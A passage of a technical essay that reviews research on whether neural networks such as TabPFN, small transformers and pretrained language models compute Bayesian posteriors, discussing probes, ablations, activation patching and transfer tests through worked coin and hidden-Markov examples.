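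The average forecast changed noticeably, first becoming wider and later skewed towards high values. Nagler and Rügamer conclude that prior-data fitted networks approximate Bayesian inference "only in a weak sense". TabPFN's predictions don't depend on the order of the rows in its context, unlike those of the language models Chlon and colleagues tested, but its predictions for different contexts are still inconsistent with each other.

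The test is limited because it started from one small dataset, and Nagler and Rügamer judged the change from a plot without showing how much an exact Bayesian's average would vary by chance over the same number of runs. By the last step, the context had grown to about 40 times its original size and consisted almost entirely of the network's own output. Small errors can build up over so many steps and lead to datasets that are improbable under the training prior, where training does little to correct the network. The first prediction could therefore be close to the posterior predictive even if there is a large change after 1,000 steps.

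Nagler and Rügamer argue that without the martingale property, sampling long continuations gives meaningless results. They use TabPFN only for the first prediction and then switch to an update rule that satisfies the property by design. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, disagree. They also saw signs that TabPFN violates the property, but they call the deviations subtle and use TabPFN for every step. They point out that the property is sufficient but not necessary for continuations to converge.

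They are right about the mathematics, but convergence alone doesn't make the result useful. The network that reads only the last toss violates the martingale property, and the share of heads in its continuations always settles at 0.5. A posterior read off those continuations would put all its probability on a fair coin, whatever the data.

Ng and colleagues therefore also checked how often the resulting 95% regions contained the true values of a model's coefficients. They used 30 sources of data, 11 synthetic and 19 real, with 100 datasets from each. The regions contained the true values 90% to 100% of the time in linear regression and 78% to 100% in classification. This is good evidence that the continuations give useful estimates of uncertainty, especially in regression. It doesn't show output match, because a procedure can have good coverage without its predictions coming from any prior.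 For many of the regression sources, the regions always contained the true values, which means they were wider than 95% regions need to be.

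## What would count as computing a posterior rather than giving the same answers another way?

Even a perfect output match would leave open how a network arrives at its predictions, because many procedures can give the same ones.

Take the coins with heads probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 again, with sequences of up to ten tosses. One way to get every prediction right is to look it up in a stored table. Another is to keep a tally $d$ of heads minus tails and put it into a formula at the end:

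$$P(\text{head next}) = 0.2 + 0.6 \times \frac{4^d}{4^d + 1}$$

A predictor can also apply Bayes' rule explicitly. It starts with even odds on the 0.8 coin, multiplies them by 4 after each head and divides them by 4 after each tail. It then averages the two coins' predictions, weighted by the resulting posterior.

| Procedure | What it holds after head, head, tail | Prediction | What has to change if the prior becomes 9 to 1 |
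|---|---|---|---|
| lookup table | the sequence, as an address | 0.68 | all 2,047 entries |
| tally | 1 | 0.68 | the formula at the end |
| running odds | 4 to 1 | 0.68 | the starting odds |

The tally is the base-4 logarithm of the odds. Anyone who knows the tally can work out the posterior, and vice versa, so the two procedures differ mainly in notation.

A real shortcut, such as the unused-outputs rule for hidden matchings, keeps less information than the posterior. After the pairs 3–4 and 7–9, a network following this rule only has to store that outputs 4 and 9 are taken. The posterior also rules out every matching that pairs 3 with 9, but no later prediction depends on this because inputs never repeat in that task.

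### Marr's levels and an older dispute

Marr's computational level describes the problem a system solves, his algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, and his implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Ku and colleagues illustrate all three with bird flight. Aerodynamics defines the problem, species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring, and muscles, bones and feathers carry out those patterns.

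The population account belongs to the computational level. A network whose outputs match those of Bayesian inference solves the computational-level problem, while a claim about its internal computation is a claim about the algorithm. Which attention layers or artificial neurons carry out that algorithm is a question of implementation. Ku and colleagues caution that the algorithmic and implementation levels are hard to separate in neural networks, so a network may not contain an algorithm that can be described separately from its weights.

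A system's mistakes can still provide clues about its algorithm, because two approximations usually go wrong in different places, while two exact procedures give identical answers. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 repeatedly estimated the probabilities of the same events. Its answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. A system that estimates a probability $p$ from $n$ sampled cases would show this pattern, because the variance of its estimate is $p(1-p)/n$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. Other procedures could also produce it.

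Psychologists were debating the difference between matching behaviour and explaining its mechanism long before anyone applied Bayes' rule to transformers. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) objected to research that tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without reference to mental processes or the brain. They compared it to behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside. They argued that Bayesian models have too much freedom, because data about mental processes don't constrain them and their assumptions about the environment rarely come from measurement. They called Bayesian inference "conceptually trivial" and argued that the choice of hypotheses and the approximations often contain strong unstated assumptions, and that it is unclear which of these are meant as psychological claims.

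In one reply, *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues denied that the position under attack exists, since Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms, representations and neural circuits. In another, *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, Gopnik openly made the stronger claim that Bayesian inference is one of the mechanisms by which children learn causal models of the world. Neither reply argues that good performance alone reveals a mechanism.

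Researchers who train small transformers can avoid some of these objections. They choose the training source, so they know the environment exactly, and they can inspect and alter every internal state. The objection about unmeasured assumptions still applies to a language model trained on web text, because nobody knows the prior.

### Four criteria

A transformer computes a posterior only if it has internal states that encode the posterior, change with evidence as Bayes' rule requires, and determine the output. A stricter criterion also requires the prior and the likelihood to be separate parts of the computation.

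The encoding criterion is easy to satisfy by accident. If heads is written as 1 and tails as −1, the sum of the tosses is the tally, which is proportional to the log odds, so a linear formula can compute the log odds exactly from the raw input, without a network. This matters for probes, which are simple models, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a quantity from a network's activations. If a probe is given the activations for every toss, it may be adding up the evidence itself. A successful probe is more informative if it is given only the activations at the latest toss, because the network must then have combined the evidence there.

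A network's architecture affects whether it must encode the posterior to produce correct outputs. Ku and colleagues note that a system can predict the next token by extracting a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary of the context that keeps everything relevant to what follows. They also note that for some data the posterior is such a summary. An LSTM carries only its memory from one toss to the next, so if it predicts correctly however the sequence continues, its memory must differ between any two contexts that require different predictions later. For the coins, the posterior must therefore be recoverable from the memory. A transformer can go back to the original tosses at every step, so it could make the same predictions without carrying a posterior forward.

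This also complicates the requirement about updating. If every state encodes the correct posterior, successive states follow Bayes' rule even if the network computed each one from scratch. A researcher would have to alter the stored posterior and then supply more evidence to find out whether the network updates it. After three heads, the posterior for the 0.8 coin is 0.985. If the researcher overwrites it with 0.5 and a fourth head arrives, a network that updates its stored posterior should move to 0.8, while one that recounts the tosses will arrive at 0.996.

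A transformer that recounts the tosses can still be using Bayes' rule, because the rule can take all the evidence at once, multiplying the odds by $4^4$ for four heads. A fairer requirement is that each toss changes the odds by the right amount, so that a head always multiplies them by 4, wherever it comes in the sequence.

A network might also encode a posterior and never use it. Activation patching tests for this by copying activations from one run of the network into another and checking whether the output changes accordingly. With the two coins, copying the posterior from a run given a tail into one given a head should change the prediction from 0.68 to 0.32, but copying the finished prediction would have the same effect.

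Adding a fair coin makes it possible to distinguish a posterior from a finished prediction. Suppose 10% of sequences come from the fair coin and 45% from each of the two biased coins. The correct probability of heads is 0.5 both after head-tail and after ten heads and ten tails, but the coin is probably biased in the short context and probably fair in the long one. If another head follows, the prediction should therefore rise to 0.65 in the short context and only to 0.52 in the long one. Copying the posterior from the short context into the long one should leave the next prediction at 0.5 but change the one after it, while copying a finished prediction of 0.5 should change neither. The test works only if later steps use the altered state instead of recomputing from the tosses.

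Separating the prior from the likelihood is the most demanding requirement. For two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and a context $c$ of independent observations $x_i$,

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid c)}{P(B \mid c)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid A)}{P(x_i \mid B)}$$

In the log posterior odds, the prior is one term and each observation adds another. If a network keeps the prior as a separate term, then raising that term by $\log 9$ should give the right predictions for a 9-to-1 prior in every context. The predicted probability of heads should go from 0.68 to 0.78 after a head, and from 0.32 to 0.62 after a tail.

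A network could fail this test and still compute the correct posterior. If it was always trained with the same prior, it could build that prior into its response to the first toss. With a 9-to-1 prior, for example, it might go straight to odds of 36 to 1 after a first head and 9 to 4 after a first tail. That is a correct use of Bayes' rule, but the network has no separate prior to change.

### The transfer test

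Bayesian decision theory combines a prior, a likelihood and the payoffs of possible actions. One way to check whether a system keeps these parts separate, without looking inside it, is to change one of them and see whether the system's behaviour adapts. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) proposed tests of this kind for people. They argued that near-ideal performance is a necessary but weak test of whether someone is using Bayesian decision theory, and they showed that a process with little resemblance to it can combine visual cues almost optimally.

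*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) describes a process that learns a separate lookup table for each pairing of prior and likelihood. With enough feedback, its responses look Bayesian on every pairing it has practised. If a familiar prior were paired with a new likelihood, the process would have to learn again from feedback, whereas a Bayesian could combine the two immediately.

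Kiryakova and colleagues tried this with 26 people, who had to find a hidden octopus along a horizontal line. Its position came from one of two normal distributions, with standard deviations of 1% and 2.5% of the screen's width, and eight scattered dots gave a noisy cue. For the first 900 trials, the dots had a standard deviation of 0.6% or 3%. A new cue with a standard deviation of 6% then appeared. For the narrower prior, an ideal observer would give the dots' average position a weight of 0.47 with the 3% cue and 0.18 with the new one. The participants didn't give the new cue significantly less weight than the 3% cue.

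In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the octopus's position was more variable on one side than the other. They did give the new cue less weight, but still far more than an ideal observer would. Sato and Kording had earlier found immediate transfer in a simpler task with one prior at a time.

The failure to transfer doesn't show that people were using a lookup table. Participants' weights were still far from ideal in a third experiment, which required no transfer because all the cues were present from the start. A transfer test is most informative for a system that already performs well on the familiar pairings, as some small transformers do.

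A transformer with fixed weights can adapt to a new prior only through information in its context. Suppose each training sequence opens with two labels. One gives the prior, either even or 9 to 1 in favour of the first coin, and the other gives the pair of coins, with heads probabilities of either 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.3. Training includes three of the four combinations but leaves out the 9-to-1 prior with the second pair. If the network is tested on that combination and the first toss is a tail, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is 0.55. A network that used even odds regardless of the prior label would give 0.41. A practical version would use many priors and many coins, so that the network had enough examples to learn what the labels mean.

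The hidden Markov network that Agarwal and colleagues trained passes a mild version of this test, because it predicts accurately when each sequence has new probability tables. But those tables come from the same distribution as in training, so the test doesn't include any type of combination that was absent from training.

A transformer's failure to adapt to a changed prior isn't evidence against Bayesian inference if nothing in the context indicates the change. An exact Bayesian predictor for the two-coin source would also keep starting from even odds if someone secretly began choosing the 0.8 coin 90% of the time.

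Changing the payoffs reveals less about a network that outputs probabilities, because anyone can use its prediction of 0.68 to work out whether a bet is worthwhile, and could do the same with a number from a lookup table. The test is informative only if the network itself chooses between actions after reading the payoffs.

Passing a transfer test is better evidence for a reusable prior and likelihood than any number of correct answers on familiar combinations. Training never supplied answers for the missing combination, so a trained network must have worked them out from what it learned on other combinations. The test still examines only outputs, though, and a lookup table that happened to include the missing combination would pass too.

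### Criteria that every network meets

Some descriptions of a network as Bayesian would apply whatever it had learned. Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, claims that every transformer with sigmoid activations performs belief propagation, whether its weights are trained, random or set by hand. Belief propagation is an algorithm for computing posteriors on a graph whose nodes are true-or-false statements. Each node collects probabilities from its neighbours and combines them. For two independent messages $m_0$ and $m_1$, with no prior preference, the result is

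$$\sigma\big(\operatorname{logit} m_0 + \operatorname{logit} m_1\big)$$

Here $\operatorname{logit} m$ is the log odds, $\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns log odds back into a probability. Two messages of 0.8 give 0.94, which is the posterior for the 0.8 coin after two heads. If the graph has no loops, enough rounds of these updates give exact posteriors. With loops, the algorithm may not converge, and when it does, the result is generally approximate.

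In the general theorem, Coppola uses a weighted version, $\sigma(w_0 \operatorname{logit} m_0 + w_1 \operatorname{logit} m_1 + b)$, and constructs the graph from the network itself. Token positions become nodes, attention patterns become the links between them, and the weights of the feed-forward layers become the rules for combining messages. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because the construction makes the two computations the same.

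After two heads, with $b = 0$, the weighted rule gives 0.94 for weights of 1 and 1, 0.5 for weights of 1 and −1, and 0.06 for weights of −1 and −1. All three count as weighted belief propagation on the network's own graph, but only the first gives the posterior for the coins. To explain why a trained network outputs 0.94, one has to identify a property that its weights have and the others lack, not one that all weights share.

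Coppola anticipates the objection that the theorem is trivial and replies that its substance is the match between the parts of a transformer and the steps of belief propagation, an algorithm nobody designed the transformer to carry out. This match could be useful, but it holds equally for a network that is always wrong. Coppola also verified the theorem with Lean, a program that checks proofs, which confirms that the theorem follows from its definitions but not that the graph is related to how the data arose.

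The translation also requires the layer's inputs to be log odds. The paper treats the stored values as probabilities and writes the feed-forward layer as sigmoids of weighted sums, with no step that converts the probabilities to log odds. Adding two stored values of 0.8 and applying a sigmoid gives 0.83, instead of the 0.94 that comes from adding their log odds.

A second theorem in the paper states that if a sigmoid transformer gives exact posteriors for all inputs on a declared graph of a certain kind, its weights must be those of exact belief propagation. For the combining rule, if both messages are 0.5, the answer must be 0.5, so $b = 0$. If only $m_1$ is 0.5, the answer must equal $m_0$, so $w_0 = 1$, and likewise $w_1 = 1$. The argument works because it is limited to rules of this one form, no two of which compute the same function. These rules don't include a lookup table or a larger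 network that spreads the calculation over several layers.

Coppola also trained a transformer with about 5,000 weights on 18,000 small random graphs. On 2,000 held-out graphs, its answers differed from the exact posteriors by 0.00075 on average. Coppola takes this to confirm that training finds the mechanism in the proof, but the comparison covers only outputs, so it is evidence only that the answers match.

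A similar problem arises when researchers start with an algorithm and search for it inside a network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction, a method that maps a network's internal states to the variables of a proposed algorithm and checks whether changing those states has the effects the algorithm predicts. They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In one experiment, language models that still had random weights and couldn't do the task got a perfect score on this check.

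Restricting the search doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logical functions and listed all candidate explanations. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and several algorithms could fit the same network's internal states.

The coin table shows how a complicated map can compute the posterior itself. The table's address is just the sequence of tosses, so a map that counts the heads and tails in the address and converts the difference into odds will recover the posterior, although the table never computes it. Researchers can guard against this by allowing only simple maps and by running the same test on untrained networks. If a network with random weights passes as easily as the trained one, the test gives no evidence about what training produced.

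### If only the predictions matter

Someone who only wants forecasts can reasonably ignore whether a network computes a posterior. If two networks give the same probabilities on every context, they have the same log loss and lead to the same bets, even if one uses a table and the other a posterior. Ku and colleagues point out that a Bayesian model can help people understand a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, so researchers can also study behaviour without first settling the mechanism.

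Nobody can check that the outputs match on every context, which is a difficulty for this view. A researcher could run all 2,047 contexts of up to ten tosses, but there are about $2 \times 10^{77}$ contexts of up to 256 tosses. For nearly all of these, confidence in a prediction has to come from averages or from knowledge of how the network works. Establishing that each toss of heads multiplies the odds by 4, wherever it appears, would cover contexts that nobody had run.

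Some people may value knowing the mechanism only for what it implies about outputs, and it might stop working outside the range researchers studied, for example on sequences longer than those in training. Knowing the mechanism also helps with changing the network. A developer who wants to change a network's prior without retraining it needs to know whether there is one quantity to change or 2,047.

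## Do the network's internal states encode and use a posterior?

Researchers can study whether a network encodes and uses a posterior through its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A transformer keeps a vector of activations, called the residual stream, for each token position. Attention layers move information between positions, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

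### Reading, removing and replacing activations

Researchers usually score a linear probe by $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variance that the probe explains on new contexts. The quantity might be, for example, the log odds on a coin. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A high score shows that the activations contain the quantity in a simple form, but it doesn't show that any later layer uses it.

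Ablation disables part of a network, such as a whole layer or one of the heads that make up an attention layer. If the predictions get worse, the network needed that part for something, though not necessarily for storing a posterior. Ablation can also cause errors by giving later layers activations unlike any they received in training. If the predictions don't change, the part may be irrelevant, or other parts may carry the same information.

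Activation patching can show that activations copied from another run affect the output. But two runs usually differ in several ways at once, so the change in the output isn't enough to tell which quantity caused it.

For the coins with heads probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, at least four quantities change as tosses arrive.

| Tosses so far | Number of tosses | Heads minus tails | Posterior for the 0.8 coin | Entropy of the posterior |
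|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| head | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 bits |
| tail | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.72 bits |
| head, tail | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| three heads | 3 | 3 | 0.985 | 0.11 bits |

The entropy is the same after a head as after a tail, so it doesn't show which coin is more likely. A network that stored only the entropy couldn't predict the next toss. A linear probe for entropy can also fail on a network that stores the posterior perfectly, because the entropy rises and then falls as the posterior goes from 0 to 1, and no linear function of the posterior does that.

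### A precursor in recurrent networks

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared the internal states of LSTMs with those of Bayes-optimal agents in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), before researchers applied the idea to transformers. They trained the LSTMs on prediction tasks, such as predicting tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The Bayes-optimal agent for these tasks is known, and its internal state is a short list of statistics, such as the numbers of heads and tails so far.

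Their test comes from computer science, where one machine simulates another if its states can be translated into the other's states so that both respond to every input the same way. They gave the same observations to an LSTM and the optimal agent, and trained a small neural network to translate between their states. They then checked whether the translated states matched the real ones and produced the right outputs. After training, one agent could approximately simulate the other.

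Translating LSTM states into counts works like a probe and shows only that the counts can be recovered from the states. Translating counts into LSTM states is a stronger test, because the LSTM's own output layers then make the prediction. If that prediction is right, a state built only from the counts contains enough information for those layers to use.

The translator was nonlinear, so it may have done some of the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues' result about arbitrarily complicated maps is a reason for caution. Finding the relevant information in an LSTM's memory is also less surprising than finding a posterior in a transformer's activations, because an LSTM, unlike a transformer, can't look back at earlier tosses.

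### The geometry of beliefs

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the output of hidden Markov models, then looked for a posterior inside the transformers. One of the hidden Markov models has three hidden states and three symbols. The posterior over its hidden states is three probabilities that sum to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state.

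To see how the point moves, suppose the process stays in its current state 80% of the time and moves to each of the other two 10% of the time. It then emits the symbol that matches its state with probability 0.6 and each other symbol with probability 0.2. The states start out equally likely. After the symbol A, the posterior is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The possible move changes it to (0.52, 0.24, 0.24), and if the next symbol is B, Bayes' rule gives

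$$\frac{(0.52 \times 0.2,\; 0.24 \times 0.6,\; 0.24 \times 0.2)}{0.296} = (0.35,\; 0.49,\; 0.16)$$

Every sequence of symbols leads to a point in the triangle. For the process that Shai and colleagues used, these points form a fractal, with smaller copies of the pattern inside larger ones. The researchers ran the transformer on many contexts, recorded its residual stream and used linear regression to predict the exact posterior from it. When they plotted the predicted points, the fractal appeared.

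In two controls, the regression showed a less clear pattern at earlier stages of training, and shuffling the posteriors among the contexts destroyed the fit. So the pattern depends on what the network learned, and the regression can't produce it from arbitrary data.

These controls leave another explanation open. With three states and three symbols, the posterior can usually be calculated from the next-symbol probabilities alone. In the example above, the probability of another A after one A is 0.408, and the posterior for the first state is

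$$\frac13 + \frac{0.408 - \tfrac13}{0.28} = 0.6$$

A network that predicts well must have these probabilities available near its output, so the regression might be recovering a finished prediction. The result is still nontrivial, because a transformer's final layer usually stores logarithms of probabilities, and the posterior isn't a linear function of those logarithms.

A second process in the same paper addresses this explanation more directly. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. If an observer knows that a group of three has just begun, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. But if the second bit is 1, the third will be 1 after a first bit of 0, and 0 after a first bit of 1. The two possible first bits therefore lead to the same next-bit prediction but different posteriors.

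Shai and colleagues could still recover the posteriors for this process, but they had to combine activations from several layers. Distances between activations also matched distances between posteriors more closely than they matched distances between next-bit predictions. This is good evidence that the network encoded a full posterior over hidden states, including parts that matter only for later predictions, but a regression can't show whether the network used that posterior.

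### How attention limits the update

The exact update processes one symbol at a time, and each step needs the result of the previous one. A single attention layer can't follow this recursion because it processes all positions at once and adds up contributions from earlier tokens. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked which update that a layer can perform is closest to the exact one.

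In their constrained update, each symbol contributes the evidence it would provide if it were the only observation, and its influence fades with distance. For the three-state example, if $b(x_s)$ is the posterior after seeing only symbol $x_s$, and $\pi$ gives each state a probability of one third, the constrained belief after $t$ symbols is

$$r_t = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{t} 0.7^{\,t-s}\,\big(b(x_s) - \pi\big)$$

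The factor 0.7 is the difference between the probability of staying in a state and the probability of moving to a particular other state. After A and then B, the sum gives (0.39, 0.51, 0.11), compared with the exact posterior of (0.35, 0.49, 0.16). After a long run of A's, the exact posterior for the first state approaches 0.885, but the sum approaches 1.22, which is too large to be a probability. Later parts of the network must correct this.

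Piotrowski and colleagues found that in one-layer transformers, the attention weights, the vectors that attention adds and the resulting geometry all closely matched these modified equations. In deeper networks, later layers refined the result. The theory predicts particular errors at an intermediate stage, so it is more specific than a claim that the posterior can be recovered somewhere. It also shows that a network can make nearly Bayesian predictions without carrying the exact posterior from one symbol to the next.

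Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, tested causally whether early layers influence what later layers extract from the context. Their task was regression with 255 weights, and the weight vector was one of 256 possibilities, each corresponding to a leaf of a binary tree. Only eight weights were non-zero, one for each branching point on the path to that leaf, and the sign of each determined the next branch. In their simplified transformer, each layer could pass on only one number averaged over the examples.

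One effective way to use eight layers is to read the weight at the root, follow its sign to the next branching point, read the weight there, and so on. A one-layer network has to choose all eight readings in advance. In the experiments, the deep networks had a lower loss than the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could compute. With a Gaussian prior, depth gave no advantage, as their theory predicts. Under that prior, the remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the values the network has already read, so those values can't help it choose what to read next.

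Each layer's keys determine what it reads from the examples. Raj and Reddy recorded the keys from one context and inserted them into a run on another, from a chosen layer onward. The loss rose sharply when the two contexts' paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. It did not rise sharply when the replacement began in a late layer or the keys came from a context with a similar path. In this architecture, the keys depend on the context only through the summary from earlier layers, so the later computation must depend on that summary.

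The summary consists of noisy measurements from which one could calculate a posterior, but the experiment doesn't show that the network assigns probabilities to the 256 possibilities, because a network that only followed the signs would be disrupted in the same way. The trained networks also had a higher loss than a simple sign-following strategy with a Bayesian final prediction.

### Ablations in the wind tunnels

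Agarwal and colleagues examined how the transformers in the Bayesian wind tunnels matched exact predictions so closely. In the task of inferring a hidden matching between inputs and outputs, disabling any one of the six layers increased the entropy error more than tenfold. Disabling one particular head in the first layer was far more harmful than disabling any other head, while many later heads were partly redundant. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the first layer sets up the hypotheses, the middle layers eliminate those inconsistent with the evidence, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise.

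The ablations show that the network relies on all its layers, but it could also do so if it used many other procedures. For example, spreading probability over the unused outputs takes an early step that connects each output to its place in the sequence and a later step that excludes outputs already used. Damage to either step would raise the error even if the network never represented a distribution over complete matchings. The normal error is also so small, at 0.003 bits, that a tenfold increase could still leave it at only 0.03 bits.

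For the hidden Markov task, Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate network without attention in its top two layers.

| Sequence length | Full network | No attention in top two layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 bits | 0.0016 bits | 21 |
| 30 | 0.0125 bits | 0.555 bits | 44 |
| 50 | 0.029 bits | 1.79 bits | 62 |

With five symbols, the entropy can't exceed 2.32 bits, so an error of 1.79 bits is close to total failure. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that late attention is essential for stable updates over long sequences. But the second network learned without late attention and may have found a different procedure, so we can't tell from its failure what late attention does in the full network. A third network without attention in two earlier layers would help to show whether late attention matters more than earlier attention.

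### Keys and values

Attention compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. The better they match, the more of that position's value vector the layer copies. Agarwal and colleagues report that in the matching task the first-layer keys for different inputs point in nearly perpendicular directions, which they describe as a basis for the hypotheses. They give an average absolute cosine of 0.052 between keys and 0.082 between random vectors, where 0 means perpendicular.

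That baseline seems too high. Random vectors in $d$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.058 for the stated 192 dimensions. The trained keys are therefore only slightly closer to perpendicular than random ones. Each of the 20 symbols also has one key direction, while the hypotheses are $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ complete matchings. Perpendicular keys make it easy to look up a symbol, but they don't represent probabilities over matchings.

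The value vectors are more directly related to uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues plotted attention outputs along the directions in which they varied most. After 100,000 training steps, the points for which the exact posterior had low entropy were still bunched together. After 150,000 steps, the points lay on a smooth curve ordered by that entropy. Over the same period, the network's predictions improved most at late positions, where few outputs remain and entropy is low.

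In this task, however, the entropy depends only on how many pairs the context has revealed. The network receives position information directly, so a curve ordered by position would also be ordered by entropy. The plot can't distinguish entropy from a count, and neither quantity determines which outputs remain.

The hidden Markov task is a better test for a posterior, because two sequences of the same length can have different entropies. When Agarwal and colleagues examined Mamba on this task, its final activations formed five clusters, according to which hidden state was most likely. A linear probe for entropy reached an $R^2$ of only 0.40, even though Mamba's output entropy was off by just 0.024 bits on average. Entropy doesn't identify the most likely state, so the clusters are evidence of something closer to a posterior, but a plot of them doesn't show whether the network encodes all five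 probabilities accurately.

### From the training loss to the mechanism

The population account explains which predictions minimise the loss, but not how training builds a mechanism that makes them. In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) try to explain this by calculating how each training step changes a single attention head.

Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $v_j$ the value vector at $j$, and $u_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at $i$. Increasing the weight on $j$ changes the loss at a rate of $b_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$, so a negative $b_{ij}$ means that $v_j$ helps. For the score $s_{ij}$, which determines the attention weight,

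$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\Big(b_{ij} - \sum_k \alpha_{ik} b_{ik}\Big)$$

Suppose a position divides its attention equally between two others, with $b = -1$ for the first and $b = 1$ for the second. The average of $b$ is 0, so the gradients for the two scores are −0.5 and 0.5. Gradient descent raises the first score and lowers the second. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on the first position, which is the helpful one, rises from 0.5 to 0.525.

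At the same time, each value vector moves to reduce the errors of the positions that attend to it:

$$\Delta v_j = -\eta \sum_i \alpha_{ij} u_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A position that helps gets more attention, which makes its value vector adapt more to the positions using it, and that makes it more helpful still. Agarwal and colleagues compare this loop to expectation–maximisation, a statistical algorithm that alternates between assigning data points to clusters and moving each cluster's centre towards its points. Here attention weights correspond to the assignments and value vectors to the centres.

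They say this is an analogy, and they don't derive a likelihood that the updates maximise or prove that each round improves one. On a simulated Markov chain, a schedule that updated values faster reached a low loss sooner than ordinary training, though both arrived at similar solutions. The analysis also fits their observation that attention patterns in the matching task changed little late in training while the value vectors kept improving.

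The equations explain how a head can specialise, but they hold equally for a head that learns non-Bayesian predictions. If someone trained the network on deliberately wrong answers, the same gradients would make it better at giving them. The prior and likelihood enter only through the errors $u_i$, which depend on the training data. The analysis also covers only one step in one head. To establish that the activations encode a posterior, one would need to show that many such steps, across several layers, lead to a computation that represents it.

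### Removing an axis from Pythia-410M

For a pretrained language model there is no exact posterior for ordinary text. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, therefore looked for the same geometry in nine pretrained models and then gave five models a task with a defined reference. Each prompt contained up to eight examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by another word to label. The reference treats the labels as noisy evidence about $\theta$, the probability that a word is positive:

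$$P(\text{label is positive} \mid \theta) = 0.1 + 0.8\,\theta$$

In four of the models, the final-layer activations moved along their main direction of variation as examples accumulated. The activations measured were value vectors in three of these models and hidden states, the layer's overall output, in Qwen2.5-7B. Position along this direction had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.65 to 0.80 with the reference entropy. The correlation was only 0.03 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values. Its value vectors, like those of most of the models, had still become lower-dimensional when the prompts were all about mathematics. This can therefore happen even when position along the main direction does not correlate with the reference entropy.

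A control raises doubts about what the direction tracks. The reference posterior depends only on how many labels of each kind there are, so shuffling the labels among the words leaves it unchanged. But when Agarwal and colleagues shuffled them, the movement largely disappeared or reversed. They treat shuffled prompts as containing no evidence, which contradicts their own formula. The result suggests that the models respond to whether labels match words.

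They then intervened on Pythia-410M, a small language model with 24 layers. At each chosen layer they found the direction $u$ along which the final token's value vectors $v$ varied most, called it the entropy axis, and removed it:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

The axis was chosen for its variance, and its correlation with the model's entropy was only about 0.27, so it accounts for about 7% of the variance in entropy.

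Removing the entropy axis at five layers lowered its correlation with entropy to 0.07, while the error against the reference and the correlation with the reference changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions left the geometry intact and slightly improved calibration. In separate tests on single layers, removing the entropy axis didn't consistently do more harm than removing a random one. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the axis is a readout of uncertainty and that the computation doesn't depend on it.

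The loss of geometry is almost automatic, because $v' \cdot u$ is zero by construction and a constant can't correlate with anything. Calibration hardly changed, which is more informative because it is evidence against these particular axes being a bottleneck. It also shows why finding a correlated direction isn't enough to establish that a network uses it.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether Pythia uses a posterior. The intervention changed value vectors but didn't remove anything directly from the residual stream, so later layers could still get the same information from there. Pythia also matched the reference poorly before the intervention. Its average entropy error was 0.44 bits, compared with 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B, so there was little Bayesian behaviour to destroy. At most, the experiment found a weak indicator of entropy, which isn't enough to determine which label is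 more likely.

### Counts in Qwen2.5-7B

Chlon and colleagues looked for counts instead. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B lists of zeros and ones and trained linear probes on the models' residual streams.

| Quantity | $R^2$, Qwen2.5-7B | $R^2$, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| number of ones and number of symbols, jointly | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| frequency of ones | 0.904 | 0.779 |
| frequency after adding pseudo-counts, as a Bayesian would | 0.926 | 0.801 |

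Once the prior is fixed, the two counts determine the posterior over the source's bias. The frequency alone is not enough, because two ones in four symbols leave much more uncertainty than 50 in 100. So the probes recovered enough information to calculate the posterior, and they recovered the raw counts better than the ratio that gives the prediction. But part of the joint score may be easy to achieve, because the number of symbols follows from the position.

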